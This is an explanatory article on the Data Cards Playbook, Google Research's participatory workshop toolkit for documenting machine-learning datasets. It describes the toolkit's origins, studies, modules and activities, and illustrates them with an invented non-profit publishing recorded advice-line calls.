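# The Data Cards Playbook: Mahima Pushkarna's participatory activities for documenting datasets

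## What the Data Cards Playbook is and how it came about

The Data Cards Playbook is a free set of workshop activities, guides and templates for teams that document machine-learning datasets, the collections of examples used to train and test AI models. Mahima Pushkarna, an interaction designer, and Andrew Zaldivar, a developer relations engineer, created it at Google Research. The activities lead up to a Data Card, a structured summary of what people need to know about a dataset, including decisions that can't be inferred from the data.

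The Playbook responds to the common problem that no single person knows everything about a dataset. One team may choose the sources, a vendor may label the examples, and an engineer may remove some of the records a year later. At the toolkit's launch, Pushkarna and Zaldivar's *The Data Cards Playbook* (2022) described this knowledge as spread across teams, individuals and time. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021) cites research by Sambasivan and colleagues, who found that insufficient documentation helped to trigger data problems in 20% of 53 cases. Teams lost time on incorrect data, and some had to abandon data altogether.

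*Data Cards* (2022), by Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, reports a series of studies in which people from very different backgrounds shared the complaint that documents meant to provide transparency were "ironically opaque". The writers of these documents used dense technical language and assumed that readers already knew the field. Non-technical colleagues struggled to interpret the documents, and decisions fell to whoever understood the dataset best.

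### What a Data Card contains

A Data Card includes some facts that are easy to compute from the dataset, such as the number of examples, and others that can't be computed from it, such as why the team collected the data or which uses it had in mind. Pushkarna and Zaldivar set a minimum of five items: the original sources, the methods of collection and annotation (the labelling of examples), the methods of training and evaluation, the intended use, and the decisions that affect a model's performance. Pushkarna gave an example of such a decision in an interview with Klimenko (2022), *Mahima Pushkarna is making data easier to understand*. A model trained on data that sorts people into two or three age groups will behave very differently from one trained on data with ten. Only the people who chose the groups can explain why they chose them.

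A Data Card begins as a template, a blank form that a team fills in for one dataset. Its smallest unit is a block, which has a title, a question, and space for instructions and an answer. The answer may be a choice from a list, a paragraph, a table, a chart or a piece of code. Blocks on the same theme form a row, and the answers become more detailed from left to right so that a hurried reader can stop early. Rows stack into sections with descriptive titles. Finished cards usually keep the titles and answers but drop the questions.

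In the template's entries on maintenance, for example, the producer (someone who creates the dataset or its documentation) first picks one of four statuses, from "Regularly Updated" to "Deprecated". The producer then adds the version number and release dates, and writes a plan for new versions, updates, errors and feedback.

Data Cards are closely related to two older kinds of document. A datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, also describes a dataset, but it is longer and consists of the creators' written answers to a set of questions. A model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, including Zaldivar, proposed in 2019, describes a trained model, in particular its evaluation and use. Pushkarna and colleagues intend Data Cards to complement both formats.

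### Mahima Pushkarna's role and views

Pushkarna's background is in design. According to her Google Research profile, *Mahima Pushkarna*, she studied at Srishti, then earned a master's in information design and data visualization at Northeastern University in Boston. She had no background in AI when she joined Google in about 2017 as the first full-time visual designer at Google Brain, then one of the company's AI research groups. She later worked in Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) team. Her earlier projects include the What-If Tool, for examining machine-learning models, and Facets, a toolkit for visualizing skews and imbalances in datasets.

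Data Cards grew out of Facets. Pushkarna told Klimenko that she, Zaldivar and their colleague Tulsee Doshi had begun to think about fairness in data and saw that hardly anyone was documenting the human decisions made during a dataset's life. A chart can show that a group of people is missing from a dataset, but only someone who was there can explain why. In the later research, she was struck that knowing what is unknown about a dataset mattered as much as knowing the rest. She was also surprised by how many people were involved and by "how fragile knowledge is" as it passes between them.

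Her main argument is that documentation needs the same care as any other product or, in the words of the 2022 paper, "must be treated as a user-centric product in and of itself". A product designer finds out who the customers are, watches them use a prototype and then changes it. The producers whom Pushkarna and colleagues observed tended instead to picture a single reader with deep technical knowledge and experience of similar datasets, and few actual readers matched that picture. Pushkarna told Klimenko that designers on engineering teams can correct such assumptions by asking simple questions early on, such as whether people have the proficiency the team assumes. She hoped Data Cards would make finding out a dataset's purpose as easy as looking up a film's rating.

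### Dates

Sources date the Playbook to either 2021 or 2022 because it debuted at a workshop long before its public launch. Data Cards are older than both events. Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson's preprint of *Data Cards* (2022) says the first was released in 2020, for a crowdsourced extension of Open Images, Google's collection of labelled photographs.

The Playbook appeared at FAccT, the Association for Computing Machinery's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, which ran online from 3 to 10 March 2021. The programme lists a workshop by Zaldivar, Pushkarna and Daniel Nanas titled "Data Cards Playbook: Participatory Activities for Dataset Documentation". Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the project's repository on the code-hosting site GitHub to 4 March 2021. The repository's citation for *Data Cards Playbook* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Nanas, 2021)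 is dated 5 March 2021. The workshop very probably took place that day, because the conference schedule grouped the workshops of this type on one day, and Partnership on AI, which organised another of them, gave 5 March as its date.

Later in 2021, Pushkarna and Zaldivar set out the format in *Data Cards*, a short position paper for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The full paper, with Oddur Kjartansson as third author, followed at FAccT, held in Seoul on 21–24 June 2022. In the interview Google published on 30 June, Pushkarna said the team had already open-sourced the Playbook. The official launch came on 17 November 2022, with a post on Google's research blog.

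The site began on GitHub Pages, GitHub's hosting service for project websites. By August 2024 it had moved to a Google Research address, and the repository had last been changed on 31 May. Sometime between January 2025 and August 2026, Google added a note to the home page, Google Research's *The Data Cards Playbook*. The note describes the Playbook as "one historical example" of an approach to documentation and warns that it may not reflect current approaches to Data Cards. It also dates the first draft to 2022, which cannot be right, given the workshop a year earlier.

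### The studies behind it

Pushkarna and colleagues developed the cards and the workshop method over 24 months, mostly by making real cards with the people who needed them. They worked with 12 teams at Google and produced 22 Data Cards for image, language, tabular, video, audio and relational datasets. The teams ranged from four members to more than 20 and included research scientists, software engineers, data analysts and programme managers. The designers saw how each team collected information, what later users of the data asked for, and how reviews worked. In the launch post, Pushkarna and Zaldivar counted 15 teams, but these were teams that used templates for "transparency artifacts", a term that also covers model cards.

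They also tested drafts on a focus group of nine people from outside the company, with backgrounds in user-experience research, policy, product design, academia and law. The participants filled in a paper questionnaire about their ideals of transparency, discussed those ideals, and wrote comments on printed drafts. From these sessions the researchers derived a working definition of transparency as a clear, plain-language explanation of what something is, what it does and why it does it.

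The researchers put questions that recurred across the 12 teams into a standard template covering 31 aspects of a dataset. They then ran an internal survey, which received 191 responses, to learn which aspects mattered most. It used MaxDiff, a technique in which people repeatedly choose the most and least important items from short lists. Priorities varied with the respondent's job and the type of data, which largely explains why the Playbook exists. If an engineer and a product manager want different information, a fixed form won't suit both, and teams need a dependable way to write their own questions.

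A three-day internal study brought together 30 experts from 16 teams, some of whom created datasets while others used or reviewed them. They quickly offered examples of poor documentation but could not produce one that was exemplary. Pushkarna and colleagues took this as a sign that reviewers needed explicit criteria, which led to the Playbook's five dimensions for rating a card.

The researchers also tried the workshop method in six fields, including healthcare data, geospatial machine learning and large language models. Teams typically arrived feeling that transparency was good, but they could not decide what a card should contain until they had agreed on what transparency meant, who the readers were and what those readers needed. The Playbook's opening activities follow the same order.

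Nearly all of this evidence comes from one company, and the researchers were designing the product they were studying. It is good evidence of where the Playbook's parts came from, but much weaker evidence that they would work elsewhere.

### Sprints, co-design and boundary objects

Pushkarna and Zaldivar modelled the Playbook on design sprints and co-design. A design sprint is a short, tightly timed series of exercises in which people with different jobs work on one problem. Participants first generate many ideas and then narrow them down, and the Playbook repeats this pattern throughout. In co-design, the people who will use a product help to design it, so future readers of a data card join the workshop and help decide what the card covers.

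The 2021 workshop already worked this way. Participants split into small groups, each with a facilitator, and worked on a fictional case. They identified the people with an interest in the dataset and what those people needed to know, then drafted the contents of the documentation and a possible order for them. Next they put together a rough proposal to criticise and looked for gaps in it. Finally, they planned how to get the answers.

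Pushkarna and colleagues call the finished card a "boundary object". The term comes from Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer's 1989 study of the amateurs and professionals who built up a zoology museum in Berkeley, and refers to an object that several groups share and each uses in its own way. A data scientist can use a Data Card to judge whether a dataset suits a benchmark, a product manager can use the same card to estimate the effect on a product, and a policy specialist can use it to check how well the data represents the people it will affect. The card gives them a common point of reference without requiring them to reach consensus. Pushkarna and Zaldivar call the meetings and procedures that keep such an object useful "boundary infrastructures", and the Playbook is largely a collection of these.

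### How the Playbook is laid out

The activities fall into four modules. Ask and Inspect deal with the template, while Answer and Audit deal with the card for a particular dataset. Pushkarna and Zaldivar counted 33 activities at the launch. Google Research's *Activities*, the list on the site, had 30 in January 2026.

| Module | What the team does | Activities in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Chooses readers, writes questions and assembles a template | 12 |
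| Inspect | Tests the template and refines it | 7 |
| Answer | Fills in the template for one dataset | 6 |
| Audit | Checks the completed card before publication | 5 |

Each entry has a difficulty level and a recommended duration, so teams can pick suitable activities. Fourteen are "Basic", nine "Moderate" and seven "Advanced". Twenty take less than an hour. Only two, assembling the template and testing it on real datasets, need several sessions.

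The rest of Google Research's site consists of reading material and tools. Patterns are pages of recommended practices, common pitfalls and ways around obstacles. *Foundations* has 18 pages on the concepts behind the activities. Of these, 11 belong to the Answer module, so help with writing the card comes more from reading than from group exercises. The *User Guide* lists eight steps, from finding collaborators to revisiting the finished card about every six months. *Labs* includes the Card Builder, a small program that turns structured text into an interactive web page. The GitHub repository adds templates for Data Cards, model cards and Healthsheets, a format for healthcare datasets.

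### One activity: the Transparency Primer

The Transparency Primer, the first activity in Ask, shows the usual format. It is a set of editable slides, part of Google Research's *The Data Cards Playbook*, with a "Basic" rating. The opening slides state the instructions and the expected outcome, a definition of transparency that can guide the team's work. The group then answers six prompts, with five minutes on the clock for each:

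1. Three words for its current experience of transparency in data
2. Three challenges to transparency in its current workflow
3. Three successful outcomes of transparency
4. Three failures of transparency
5. What transparency in data is
6. What transparency in data is not

A facilitator types the answers onto the slides. The five minutes are a recommendation. With the suggested timings, the prompts take half an hour.

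The activity closes with a checklist of four things the team should now have: a definition of transparency, a shared understanding of what does and does not count as transparency, an idea of what success and failure look like, and a sense of where transparency arises in its workflow. The prompts lead directly to the first three. Only the question about challenges touches on the workflow, so a facilitator may have to raise the fourth separately.

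Teams are free to make such changes because the Playbook carries a Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike 4.0 licence, which allows anyone to share and adapt it if they credit the source and release their adaptations on the same terms. However, Ecosyste.ms lists the repository under Apache 2.0, a common software licence, so anyone reusing the site's code should check which terms apply.

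## Choosing the readers and writing the questions

After the Transparency Primer, the rest of the Ask module takes a team through choosing its readers, writing its questions and building its template, in that order. In an invented example, a non-profit with six staff runs a telephone advice line for farmers who speak a minority language. It has 50 hours of recorded calls from 320 callers and wants to publish them as training data for speech recognition. A project manager, a linguist and an engineer put the dataset together.

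### Writing a brief

The brief is a short statement of what the team wants from its cards. In Google Research's *Your Data Card Brief*, the group spends five minutes on each of four prompts and gives three answers to each:

1. The goals of the dataset
2. The goals of the Data Card
3. The circumstances that would count as success for the card
4. The circumstances in which the card would be a "wasted investment"

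The group then has 15 minutes to write the brief, which states what the team hopes to do with Data Cards, how it will measure success and what it has deliberately left out. If the aims are already settled, the facilitator can skip the prompts and go through the existing brief.

The fourth prompt is probably the most useful, because a team can easily list goals for a document that nobody needs. Google Research suggests thinking about mundane tasks and easily preventable failures. Its slides distinguish three levels of documentation. "Observable" documentation covers what anyone can easily get from the data, such as its size and licence, so a card that stops at this level does little more than save readers some searching. "Explainable" documentation adds the rules and reasons that shaped the data, and "understandable" documentation gives people what they need to make responsible decisions about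 using the data.

The non-profit might decide that its card would have failed if outside engineers still had to phone the linguist to ask what the dialect labels meant. The team would then know that the card has to explain those labels.

### Mapping the stakeholders

The team next uses Google Research's *Map your Stakeholders* to sort everyone involved in the dataset's life cycle into producers, agents and users, with ten subtypes in total. An agent is a person who reads the card and can decide how to use the dataset, or whether others should use it. A user is someone who uses a product built on the data, or whose data goes into that product.

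| Group | Subtype | Who belongs to it | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | Source | People whose data or behaviour the dataset contains | The 320 callers |
| | Core | The team that makes and publishes the dataset | The project manager, linguist and engineer |
| | Adjacent | People recruited to collect, label or advise | Freelance transcribers |
| | Impacted | People who maintain, host or monitor the dataset | A university archive that stores the files |
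| Agents (readers) | Core | People who use the dataset in products or research | A speech engineer at a software company; a university researcher |
| | Adjacent | People who make decisions about the dataset without using it | A data-protection adviser at the foundation that pays for the project |
| | Impacted | Professionals whose work depends on the data staying available | The manager of the advice line |
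| Users | Typical | People with an ordinary experience of the product | Callers whom the software understands |
| | Impacted | People whom the product affects unusually well or badly | Callers whose dialect it gets wrong |
| | Contributors | People who supply new data by using the product | Callers who agree to further recording |

Participants spend five minutes per group listing its members, then combine the lists on one page and note who will probably fill in the card and who will probably read it. The worksheets have space for all three groups under both headings, because one person can belong to several groups. In the example, the callers are both source producers and users. The linguist and the engineer would fill in most of the card, but the transcribers need to contribute too, because only they know what they did when a word was inaudible.

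The map includes users, but they are not the intended readers. Google Research reasons that users need different explanations and controls, inside the product. A recorded message at the start of a call would help a farmer more than a table of dialect counts. Listing users still helps the team see who might be harmed if someone misused the dataset.

Google's *Module 1*, a self-guided online lab, offers a shorter version of the exercise. The learner lists the producers, agents and users, then fills in a single template with each person's role in making the cards and purpose in using them.

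### Ranking the readers

The mapping activity ends with a ranked list of up to six readers. If the group can't agree on the order, it can use Google Research's *Priority Matrix*, a two-by-two grid. The suggested criteria are how often a reader will use the dataset and how much the dataset's success depends on that reader's review or approval. The group can break ties by considering how the dataset might affect each reader once it is in production. Teams may use their own criteria instead.

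The speech engineer in the example comes first, because the engineer will use the recordings constantly and the project needs the company's approval. The data-protection adviser and the university researcher each meet one criterion. The adviser will never open the recordings but can stop their publication, and the researcher will use them every week but has no say over their release. The tie-breaker puts the adviser second and the researcher third, because the foundation would have to answer for any leak of personal details. The advice line's manager meets neither criterion and comes last.

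The suggested criteria favour readers who matter to the producers. The effect on the reader is used only to break ties, so a team with sensitive data may want to make it one of the two main criteria.

The team also considers each reader's data fluency and domain expertise. Data fluency is familiarity and comfort with data from any field, and domain expertise is knowledge of the field that the dataset describes. Google Research's *Align on Agents* provides a five-point scale for each. The fluency scale runs from no experience of data to skill in handling it across many fields, and the expertise scale runs from no knowledge of the field to the ability to answer critical questions about it. The speech engineer might score 5 for fluency and 1 for knowledge of the language, so the card would have to explain the dialect names. The adviser might score 2 and 1, and would also need the technical measures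 explained. Pushkarna and colleagues recommend writing so that the least proficient reader can understand the card efficiently, while more proficient readers can find further detail.

In Align on Agents, a team also interviews its readers. Google Research rates the activity "Advanced" and recommends it to teams that don't yet know what their readers need or that want to check their assumptions. Using a 15-minute timer, the interviewer fills in a worksheet for each reader, recording their proficiency, the three main tasks they will use the dataset for and the three they will use the card for. The two sets can differ a good deal. In one sample worksheet, a software engineer uses the dataset to build a product but uses the card to check licences and data quality and to support a launch review.

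Interviews help a small team most when its highest-ranked readers work elsewhere. The non-profit should talk to the speech engineer and the adviser, because it would otherwise have to guess their needs. It could skip the interviews if both were already taking part in the workshop.

### Finding the lenses

The team can now write down what its readers want to know as Agent Information Journeys, sentences that each combine a reader, a lens and several scopes. The lens is what the reader wants to know, and the scopes are the questions that break it down. In an example from Google Research's *Define your Agent Information Journeys*, a machine-learning engineer wants to know about the source of a dataset, and asks who owns it, how and when its owners collected the data, and how they sampled it. A policy aide wants to know how someone might misuse the data, and asks about its intended use, its known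 risks and how people can seek redress. Google Research's *Agent Information Journeys* recommends starting from the reader's task, then working out what information the task requires and how the reader would arrive at it.

People often write a scope when they mean to write a lens. According to Google Research's *Lens Brainstorm*, anything you can answer simply is a scope. "Was the data collected by phone?" is a scope because "yes" fully answers it. "The data collection process and rationale" is a lens because it leads to many questions. A good lens is also short, contains one idea and would apply to many datasets.

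Lenses Voting is the quickest of the three main ways to find lenses. Participants vote on commonly documented lenses, then discuss where they agree and disagree. Google Research allows less than half an hour for it. Voting identifies the expected subjects but is unlikely to reveal something peculiar to one dataset.

The free brainstorm is better for that. Each participant spends 10 minutes writing lenses for the chosen readers. The group then spends 15 minutes clustering them and 10 minutes writing one to three final lenses for each cluster. The slide for the final lenses comes before the one for clustering, so a facilitator should swap them. The results depend heavily on who takes part. Three people who built a dataset may list everything they remember doing and miss what a newcomer would ask.

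Google Research's *OFTEn Lens Brainstorm* is a more systematic method. OFTEn stands for five stages in a dataset's life: Origins, Factuals, Transformations, Experience and n=1 (single examples). Participants spend ten minutes writing lenses under each heading and another ten sorting lenses from earlier sessions into the same columns. An empty column suggests a gap. The sorting requires some judgement, and Google Research puts several sample lenses, including the one on labelling, under two stages.

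A team can also combine these methods. The non-profit could vote first, then brainstorm with the speech engineer present, and finally sort the results by stage. A team short on time can skip all three and use the basic Agent Information Journeys activity, in which each person writes six complete journeys in 12 minutes and the group then spends 15 minutes clustering them.

### The 31 common themes

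A team that wants a ready-made list for its vote can use the 31 themes in Pushkarna and colleagues' standard template. Many of the Playbook's sample lenses repeat them almost word for word. The paper gives them as a plain list, but they fall roughly into six groups:

- **Ownership and rules:** publishers, funding, access restrictions, retention and deletion, and regulations and licences
- **Purpose and use:** reasons for creating the dataset, intended applications, safety, use with other datasets, and past use and performance
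- **Contents:** features (the recorded properties of each example), missing attributes, type and format, typical and unusual examples, descriptive statistics, known patterns such as biases, human attributes, and fairness evaluations
- **Production:** original sources, collection, cleaning and processing, rating, labelling, validation, rules for settling disagreements between labellers, and technical infrastructure
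- **Upkeep:** updates, maintenance status, and differences between versions
- **Background knowledge:** definitions of technical terms, and the expertise a reader needs

The 191 Google staff who answered the MaxDiff survey ranked these themes by importance, but the paper doesn't give the ranking, so other organisations can't see which themes engineers or policy specialists put first. Even a published ranking would only show what people at one company thought they needed. Pushkarna and colleagues call for further research, across several industries, on how important each kind of content is to readers' tasks.

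### Turning a lens into questions

Scopes come in sets of three, which the Playbook names after optical instruments. Google Research's *Scopes Brainstorm* illustrates them with S/PII, or sensitive and personally identifiable information:

- A **telescopic** question is about a general attribute that many datasets share: "Does this dataset contain S/PII?" The answer is a yes or no, or a choice from a list.
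- A **periscopic** question is about something observable in this particular dataset: "Which features in the dataset contain S/PII?" The answer is usually a number, a short description or a table.
- A **microscopic** question is about reasons and decisions: "How was S/PII handled in this dataset?" The answer is usually a paragraph or more.

A card needs all three kinds of question. A card with only telescopic questions states the obvious, although the answers show readers where to begin and can serve as search tags in a large collection of cards. Periscopic questions alone produce a technical list that doesn't explain why anything matters. Google Research's *Optics* warns that if all the questions are microscopic, readers get lost in the details and miss the bigger picture. Pushkarna and colleagues accept that some topics need more of one kind than another, so the numbers don't have to be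 equal.

They also found that telescopic questions were the easiest to answer and among the least useful. Periscopic answers often come straight from the data, so software can produce many of them. Microscopic questions were the hardest, because producers had to explain things they had never written down. A tired team will be tempted to drop these questions but should probably keep them, since nobody can recover the answers from the files later.

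In the Scopes Brainstorm, each participant receives a worksheet for each lens, with room for three sets of questions and the answers they expect. Five minutes is short for nine questions, so it makes sense to treat the spaces as a maximum. The group then clusters the questions for 15 minutes. A simpler activity, Google Research's *Questions with Optics*, allows 15 minutes for a single sheet that covers three lenses, with one set of questions for each.

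One full information journey for the non-profit might read: "As a speech engineer, I want to know which speakers the recordings represent, so I ask:

- Which characteristics of the speakers does the dataset record? (telescopic)
- How many speakers and hours of speech are there in each group? (periscopic)
- How did you recruit the speakers, and why are some groups scarce?" (microscopic)

### Using OFTEn to generate questions

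Some subjects matter throughout a dataset's life, and a single set of three questions won't cover them. Pushkarna and colleagues take consent as their example. They draw a grid with the five OFTEn stages down the side and "who", "what", "when", "where" and "why" across the top, then try to write a question in each cell. These are some of the results, in shortened form:

| Stage | What it covers | Questions about consent |
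|---|---|---|
| Origins | Plans, sources and early decisions | Who set the terms of consent? When do they expire? |
| Factuals | The collected data and its measurable properties | How many data points came with consent? What happened if someone withdrew it? |
| Transformations | Cleaning, labelling and other changes | Who keeps track of consent? Which changes to the data does it allow? |
| Experience | Use of the dataset in practice | Who may use the data, and for what? When must the team ask for consent again? |
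| n=1 | Single examples | What does the consent form look like? What does a data point with partial consent look like? |

The full grid has entries in 21 of its 25 cells. Some entries are uncomfortable, such as a request to explain what justifies using data without consent. A team that thinks of consent as a form people sign on the first day would probably miss most of the entries. The non-profit's callers agreed to be recorded so that the advice line could improve. To answer the questions under Experience, the team would have to check whether that agreement also allows publication.

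OFTEn can also serve as a check on a finished template, which is how the Inspect module uses it.

### Assembling the template

In Google Research's *Assemble your Template*, lenses become section titles and scopes become the questions beneath them. Each row runs from telescopic questions on the left to microscopic ones on the right. The team merges overlapping questions, even from different lenses, and turns similar telescopic questions into answer choices. If three people at the non-profit ask whether the dataset records age, gender and dialect, the template needs only one question with those options and "Other (please specify)". Google Research also recommends answer choices that spell out the conditions instead of a bare yes or no.

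Each row can have a condition, under the heading "Include this when", so that producers see only relevant questions. The example in the slides is a section on a dataset's publishers, which applies when the card will be public. It also has questions about the creators, for datasets that someone else publishes.

The speech engineer's information journey would produce a row like this, under the title "Speakers represented":

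| Include this when | Telescopic | Periscopic | Microscopic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset contains recorded speech | Which characteristics of the speakers does the dataset record? *Age group, gender, dialect, first language, none, other (please specify)* | How many speakers and hours of speech are there in each group? *Table* | How did you recruit the speakers, and why are any groups missing or scarce? *Paragraph* |

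The non-profit does not need the condition while it has only one dataset. The condition becomes useful if the team later uses the same template to document a collection of farmers' written questions.

### How long it takes

Google Research gives no total time for these activities, but the slide timers add up to 390 minutes, or six and a half hours, for a template with eight lenses. The brief takes 35 minutes, the stakeholder map 40 and the lens brainstorm 35. Writing scopes takes 160 minutes, at 20 per lens, and assembling the template takes 120, at 15 per lens.

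This is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out the Transparency Primer, the Priority Matrix and any interviews, and Google Research lists "multiple sessions" for assembly alone. Each additional lens adds 35 minutes, so a team that made each of the 31 themes a separate lens would need about 20 hours. A small organisation can save time most easily by choosing fewer lenses.

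## Testing the template, filling it in and reviewing the card

A good template does not guarantee good cards. Pushkarna and colleagues worked with more than 18 producers to learn how they created and maintained Data Cards, then checked their observations in a study with ten interviewees. Four habits caused problems:

- Producers often copied the finished card of a similar dataset instead of starting from the blank template. This saved time, but in the preprint Pushkarna and colleagues describe the result as "identical but inaccurate responses". Errors in the original card spread to the copies.
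- They deleted questions that seemed irrelevant. If one of these turned out to matter, nobody could recover it from the copied card.
- They reworded questions to suit their own data. Each change made sense for one card, but the cards drifted apart, and bringing them back into line with an updated template took a lot of work.
- They wrote "N/A" when they were unsure of an answer. A reader then can't tell whether the question doesn't apply, nobody knows the answer or the publisher is withholding it.

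Some of these habits point to problems with the template. Producers have less reason to delete or reword questions that fit their data, so a team tests the template in the Inspect module before other people rely on it.

### Scoring the template

The quickest way to find awkward questions is to score the template against four heuristics, or rules of thumb. In Google Research's *Heuristics Evaluation*, the group scores three criteria per heuristic from 0 to 10, for a maximum of 30 points per heuristic, and notes what to improve. The exercise takes an hour, with 15 minutes for each heuristic.

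The non-profit from the previous section, which wants to publish 50 hours of calls to its advice line, might arrive at these scores:

| Heuristic | Criteria and scores | Total | Main comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Standard terms (8), recognisable order (8), one meaning per term (5) | 21 | "Dialect" and "variety" mean the same thing |
| Comprehensive | Complete (4), purposeful (7), sufficient depth (7) | 18 | Few questions about how people use the recordings |
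| Intelligible | Relevant (8), understandable (6), effective (7) | 21 | Transcribers don't know the word "adjudication" |
| Concise | Clear at a glance (8), easy to grasp (7), enough context (7) | 22 | No serious problems |

The template scores 82 out of 120. Google Research sets no pass mark, and the comments are more useful than the total, which doesn't show that the template scored 4 for completeness. The completeness score gives the team a reason to look more closely at what the template covers.

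### Counting questions by life stage

For this the team can use Google Research's *OFTEn Distribution*. The group sorts its questions into the five OFTEn stages, separating "definitive" questions, which clearly belong to a stage, from "provisional" ones, which might. It then counts them and lists what is missing. The non-profit's 24 questions are lopsided:

| Stage | Definitive | Provisional | Total | Total after the fix |
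|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origins | 6 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Factuals | 8 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Transformations | 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Experience | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| n=1 (single examples) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Seventeen of the 24 questions are about planning and collecting the data, which is what the team remembers best. To correct this imbalance, the team adds three questions under Experience: whether anyone has trained software on the recordings, how accurate that software was for each dialect, and which uses people should avoid and why. It also adds space for two example calls, a typical one with its transcript and one with inaudible words.

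The stages don't need equal numbers of questions. A low count is only a reason to look for gaps, and a high count may include several poor questions. Some of the new questions won't have answers at first because nobody has used the recordings yet, but the team will have a place to record what later users find.

On its website, Google Research recommends spending less than 30 minutes on this activity, but the slides allow 25 minutes for each of the five stages, or just over two hours in total. There are only 24 questions, so a team could probably sort them all in one short session and discuss only the stages with obvious gaps.

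### Trying the template on real datasets

People who write a template's questions know what they meant, so they are poor judges of whether the questions are clear. In Google Research's *Data Test your Template* activity, the team chooses two or three representative datasets, sets a deadline and gives the template to the people responsible for those datasets. These people create real cards and record any difficulties in a friction log.

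Google Research's *Friction Log* is a form on which producers describe each difficulty. They write down the task, the steps they took, what should have happened and what did happen. Colour codes show how frustrating the experience was, and producers may be blunt. A useful entry also suggests a solution. The producers then go through their logs with the template's owners, who sort the observations on a grid by whether they were successful and whether they led to an outcome, such as the release of a card.

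The non-profit could test its template on the calls and on a collection of farmers' written questions. When the linguist fills in the second card, the row "Speakers represented" turns out to apply only to recorded speech. Readers of that card also need to know whose questions the collection contains, so the linguist is tempted to change "speakers" to "writers". The team notices the problem in the log before the two cards have different wording. It renames the row "People represented" for both datasets and removes the condition limiting it to recorded speech.

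Once a template is in wider use, its owners can track such changes. Google Research's *Telemetry at Scale* proposes an "edit ratio", the number of cards made from a template divided by the number of edits to it. Ten cards and two edits give a ratio of five. A higher ratio suggests that the template suits a wider range of datasets, though it could also mean that producers are putting up with questions that don't fit.

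### Deciding which answers to automate

Before producers start writing, the team can decide which answers software should supply. In Google Research's *Three Buckets*, the group discusses the template with future readers and puts each question under one of three headings, with 20 minutes for each:

| Heading | Kind of answer | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| "Automate this!" | Software can produce it, and it needs no explanation | Total hours of speech |
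| "Augment this!" | Software can produce it, but someone must explain it | Hours per dialect, with a note on how the linguist assigned the labels |
| "Write this!" | Only a person can give it | Why the team chose those dialect labels |

Producers often asked Pushkarna and colleagues for more automation. Counts and statistical summaries are well suited to it, because software can compute them more accurately than a person and recompute them when the data changes. Pushkarna and colleagues argue that accurate automation also helps prevent people from misrepresenting a poor dataset as legitimate. However, the researchers found that readers felt strongly that some fields should not be automated, especially those with assumptions or rationales that help people interpret results.

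Readers had good reason to object, because a language model's explanation of the dialect labels can be plausible but is still a guess unless somebody recorded the real one.

The team can use Google Research's *Question to Answer (Q2A) Blueprint* to prepare guidance for questions that only a person can answer. The blueprint outlines answers about customisations, processes, performance and rejected alternatives. To explain a choice of method, for example, a producer would list the approaches the team considered, its reasons for rejecting some of them, and the benefits and risks of the one it used. Writing the guidance takes about 15 minutes per question.

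### Filling in the card

The Answer module begins once the template is ready. Google Research recommends gathering existing papers, code, emails and slides first, then working through the whole card several times in this order:

1. Decide which questions are relevant to the dataset.
2. Answer the multiple-choice questions, which set the context for the more detailed ones.
3. Add links to relevant documents under every question.
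4. Fill in the easy answers from those documents.
5. Write the detailed answers, consulting colleagues or running new analyses where necessary.
6. Summarise the linked documents, so that readers without access still learn the main point.

Producers working in this order find their evidence before they write, so colleagues can suggest better sources early on and producers have less need to copy another card. Marking an irrelevant question as inapplicable is safer than deleting it, because someone can still answer it if the dataset changes.

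Filling in a template can take a few hours, but reviews and slow replies from colleagues can make the process much longer. Google Research suggests leaving time for at least two or three extra analyses.

The team can decide how much to write by filling in the table in Google Research's *Plan and Evaluate your Template*, which has a row for each of up to five readers. The columns cover each reader's decision, what they want from the card, the content they need and how detailed it should be. The speech engineer in the example must decide whether to train software on the calls and needs technical details and any past results. The foundation's data-protection adviser must decide whether to allow publication and needs a plain account of consent and privacy.

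The same table helps the team check the draft. For each answer that won't help a reader, the team notes a solution and rates the severity from 1 (a catastrophic problem that it must fix before release) to 5 (no problem). Google Research offers this check as a substitute when a team can't get feedback from actual readers. Its user guide also recommends checking the card before publication for unexplained acronyms, vague statements and unclear accounts of what is unknown.

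### Stating what is unknown

Google Research's *Avoid Vague or Non-answers* reserves "N/A" for fields that don't apply at all and provides more precise terms for everything else:

| Term | When to use it | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| N/A | The entire field does not apply | An equivalent that does apply |
| Unknown | The publishers have not tested it | Tests that someone could run, or tests already done |
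| Unavailable | The information exists, but the producer cannot get it | The reason |
| Inconclusive | An analysis gave no clear answer | The analyses and their hypotheses |
| Insignificant | An analysis found no significant result | The analyses and the null hypothesis (usually that there is no effect) |
| In progress | The information is not ready | The current date and the expected completion date |
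| Proprietary | The publisher cannot release the details | A general description that is safe to publish |
| Confidential | The producer cannot give the information as it stands | The reason, and a description or hypothetical example |

The non-profit's template has a question about how the team recruited the people in the dataset and why any groups are missing or scarce. A tired producer might write:

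> We recruited speakers through the advice line. Missing groups: N/A.

A better answer would be:

> We invited everyone who phoned the advice line between March and August, and 320 callers agreed. Only 19 of them are under 25. We don't know why, because we did not record who refused. Younger farmers may have phoned less often or refused more often, and a short survey of young farmers could help to show which.

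The second answer is still incomplete, but the speech engineer now knows that young voices are scarce and that the team can't explain why. The engineer could collect more young voices or test the software on young callers before releasing it.

### Limitations and causes of harm

Producers may find it hard to think of a dataset's limitations from scratch. In Google Research's *Limitations, Benefits, and Uses* activity, the team and outside experts consider seven attributes. Three concern the data itself: the people it represents, its environments and cultures, and the instruments used to collect it. Three depend on how people use it: uses that others might confuse with the intended one, its role in training or testing a model, and known problems in AI development. The seventh, validity over time, belongs to both groups. For example, a ten-year-old dataset on credit-card fraud may be out of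 date because people now use their cards differently.

For each attribute, the group lists a benefit, when that benefit disappears, suitable and unsuitable uses, the evidence readers need and ways to work around any limitations. In the example, the recordings were made by telephone. This is a benefit for software that will answer phone calls but a limitation for an app that uses a better microphone, so the card should recommend testing the app on its own recordings.

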